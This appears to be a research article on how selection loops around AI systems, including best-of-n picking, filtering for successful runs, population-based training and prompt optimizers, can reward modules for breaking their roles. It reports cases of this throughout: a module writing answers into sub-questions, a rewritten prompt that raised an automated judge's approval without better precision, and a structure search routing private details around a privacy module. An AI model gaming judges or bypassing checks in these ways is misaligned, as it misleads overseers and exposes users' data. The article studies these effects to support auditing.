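Suppose a developer trains the vision module of the cup-finding robot 16 times, each time from different random weights and only on measured cup positions. Each version tends to overstate or understate distances, but these errors average zero across versions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres. The robot's arm stops short, so it tends to succeed more often with versions that overstate distances, and the correlation between a version's overstatement and the robot's success rate is 0.6. The developer keeps the version with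 the highest success rate.

If errors and success rates follow a joint normal distribution, the expected error of that version is

ρ · m · σ = 0.6 · 1.77 · 0.5 cm = 0.53 cm

where ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and m is how many standard deviations the best of 16 normal draws lies above the mean, on average. An error of 0.53 centimetres is larger than that of about 86% of versions trained in the same way. The module's own training record would not reveal this, because all 16 versions learned from the same labels. An auditor would have to compare the chosen version with the rejected ones, which developers may have deleted.

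Training more versions increases the shift only slowly. With 1,000 versions, m is 3.24 and the expected error is 0.97 centimetres. Checkpoints from a single training run resemble one another, so choosing among them would usually shift the module less.

Repeated selection can have a larger effect. Suppose the developer makes 16 variants of each round's winner, and these inherit its error and vary as much as the first versions did. After four rounds, the expected error would be 2.1 centimetres, enough to compensate for an arm that stops two centimetres short. In practice, the correlation would weaken as the error approached two centimetres, and further training on measured positions would reduce the error.

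### Learning only from successful runs

Some methods run the whole system many times, keep the runs that ended well, and train each module to imitate its own part in them. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 methods, describes several. DSPy collects examples from successful runs to put into prompts, and can also train the weights on them. SiriuS gives its modules roles such as physicist and mathematician, then trains each one separately on its own inputs and outputs from high-scoring runs.

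Even when modules are trained separately, outcome pressure reaches them if their training data is filtered for successful runs. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average first update from imitating successful runs points in the same direction as the reinforcement-learning update described at the start, with a baseline of zero.

Take a module that should split a question into sub-questions for a weaker module to answer. In 10% of runs it breaks its role by writing the final answer into a sub-question. The system succeeds in 80% of those runs and in 30% of the others. The rule-breaking runs then make up

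0.10 · 0.80 / (0.10 · 0.80 + 0.90 · 0.30) = 23%

of the successful ones. If the module learns to imitate these exactly and the success rates stay the same, the share rises to 44% after a second round and 68% after a third. An auditor with access to all the runs could see the pressure directly, because the module breaks its role in 23% of the kept runs but only 3% of the discarded ones.

Cao and colleagues observed this kind of shift under reinforcement learning on the final answer. In one system, a module that split questions into sub-questions worked with a much weaker module, and the share of sub-questions that contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. In the other system, the reader was supposed to answer from a retrieved passage. The researchers swapped in passages that implied the opposite answer, and the reader followed them 86% of the time at first but less than 60% of the time later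 in training.

### An outer loop that restored a hidden incentive

The classic experiment on this problem has a training boundary but no modules. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their future results by changing their own future inputs. It calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. One way to hide an incentive to influence the future is to train the learner only on its immediate reward.

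In their main test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next move's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Agents trained with reinforcement learning that ignored all future rewards should have learned to defect, and almost all of them did.

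Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The comparison used only the reward on the last move of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the inner training still rewarded only defection.

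This happened even when the outer loop compared agents after every move, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated on the previous move as well, which raises its current reward. A longer time horizon can also restore the incentive. With an outer loop that added up rewards over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one move. The learning algorithm mattered too. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, produced mostly cooperative agents in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop, although the researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this possible.

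A second experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A recommender could therefore become more accurate by making its audience easier to predict. Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy every ten steps made accuracy rise faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and the mix of users. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those under selection caused larger changes than equally accurate ones without it.

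The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits another learner. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, although agents in populations of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the loop compared them after every move. In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies diverge and need different recommendations.

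A developer of a composite system could similarly rotate each version of an upstream module among several downstream modules before scoring it. That would make a private code between two modules less useful. Rotation would not help with a fault that all the downstream modules share, such as arms that all stop short.

The experiment is also relevant to MONA, the method that keeps later rewards from reaching earlier steps. A developer who trained several models with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward could restore some of the incentive that MONA removes.

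The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has released code for replicating part of the game experiment, but nobody appears to have published a replication with a composite system or a current language model. *AI mistake seeding* speculates that a population-based loop around language-model training could favor strategies that give up reward in one round to earn more in a later one.

### Searching for better prompts

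Prompt optimizers are now the most common setting for this kind of selection in systems built from language models. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimizer that leaves all weights fixed and repeats the following steps:

- It runs the system on a few examples and records what each module read and wrote.
- A language model reads this record, the score and any written feedback, then rewrites one module's prompt.
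- If the new prompt raises the score on the same examples, GEPA adds the changed system to a pool and tests it on a validation set.
- It picks the next system to modify from those that did best on at least one validation example.

At the end, GEPA returns the system with the highest average validation score. The table gives average test scores over six benchmarks on subjects including question answering, mathematics and privacy.

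| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 (prompt search) | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad (prompt search) | not tested | 59.1 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs of the system per benchmark. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 and scored higher only on competition mathematics (38.0 versus 32.0). This ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites later studies in which simpler prompt search or changes to weights did better on some tasks.

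These results measure task performance, not whether the modules kept their roles. GEPA can use feedback on a single module, such as whether a search found the right document, but it keeps a new prompt only if the prompt raises the score. One published prompt suggests how a role can expand. The original instruction told a module to produce a search query from a question and a summary. The optimized version tells it to infer which related entities might supply the missing information, and gives the population of the Madeira archipelago as an example. This may be what a good searcher should do, but it also encourages the module to guess at answers from its own knowledge.

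*C-Evolve*, an optimizer by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), bases selection even less on a prompt's own work. It runs several differently prompted copies of a system and combines their answers, usually by majority vote. After a warm-up, it scores each set of prompts by the average result of the groups that include it. A set can therefore be kept because it complements the others, even if its own answers are worse. C-Evolve reached 70.7% on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, and its developers report that it outperformed GEPA.

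Wahi reports that rewriting a prompt in a production system raised the rate at which an automated judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. In a separate incident, mislabelled examples led the optimizer to remove correct compliance rules. These are one developer's observations, not a controlled study, but both changes could affect a downstream module or an auditor who relies on the text.

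Cao and colleagues point out that optimizers such as DSPy and TextGrad do not include module roles in their objectives. They propose penalizing changes in how a role prompt shifts a module's predictions, but this penalty does not apply when the optimizer rewrites the prompt. Their tests would still work, because they only involve swapping a passage or counting the answers in sub-questions. Nobody appears to have run such tests before and after prompt optimization.

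### Searching over connections

Half of the 26 methods in the survey by Lee, Yi and colleagues can also change a system's structure. GPTSwarm represents the system as a graph and adjusts its links, while ADAS and AFlow represent it as Python code and rewrite the code. The number of possible designs grows quickly with the number of modules. Five modules in a fixed order have ten possible forward links, each of which can be on or off, giving 1,024 combinations.

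A search of this kind can defeat a module's purpose without changing the module. In the system where one module removes private details from a request before an outside model sees it, a direct link from the user to the outside model might improve the answers. A search that scored only the answers would then keep the link. The privacy module would still pass every test of its own output, but private details would reach the outside model through the link.

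An auditor can easily compare a graph or program with its previous version. But some links are active only for certain inputs, so the auditor would also need logs of which messages the modules sent.

### When selection is weaker than a gradient

Some researchers, including Matt MacDermott in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), argue that selection differs in kind from training and is much safer. MacDermott imagines that one training method in ten produces an aligned AI system, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard each system that fails and try another method, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train systems to pass the test, the chance probably stays near 10%, because a misaligned system needs only a small change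 in its weights to pass.

The argument supports using role tests to reject versions of a module. Selecting versions by final score is riskier, because the same arithmetic favors versions that break their roles when doing so improves the score. Still, a single selection is unlikely to find rare behavior. If ordinary training produces some behavior in one version in a million, the best of 16 will show it at most 16 times in a million. A gradient can build the same behavior through many small steps that each improve the score slightly.

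This limit applies to a single choice among independent versions. Population-based training, repeated filtering and GEPA start each round from earlier winners, so small changes can accumulate. MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next, though he thinks this is much closer to random search than to gradient descent. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the clean division between validation and training because most training objectives already correlate with alignment to some degree.

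Wahi cites an upper limit of ln n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence from the original distribution for selection among n sampled outputs. The limit is 1.84 for 16 outputs and 5.91 for 1,000. Capping a prompt's length gives no comparable limit. Wahi also warns that a small divergence does not guarantee safety, because selection can favor a fault that was already common.

Selection is more visible than a gradient if developers keep the rejected candidates. GEPA records the parent of each system in its pool, so an auditor could trace a prompt back through every accepted edit. But the auditor may not be able to tell what an edit does by reading it. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA, a prompt optimizer, in reverse to find instructions that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. The optimizer added harmless facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a short prompt and left the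 task unchanged. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.
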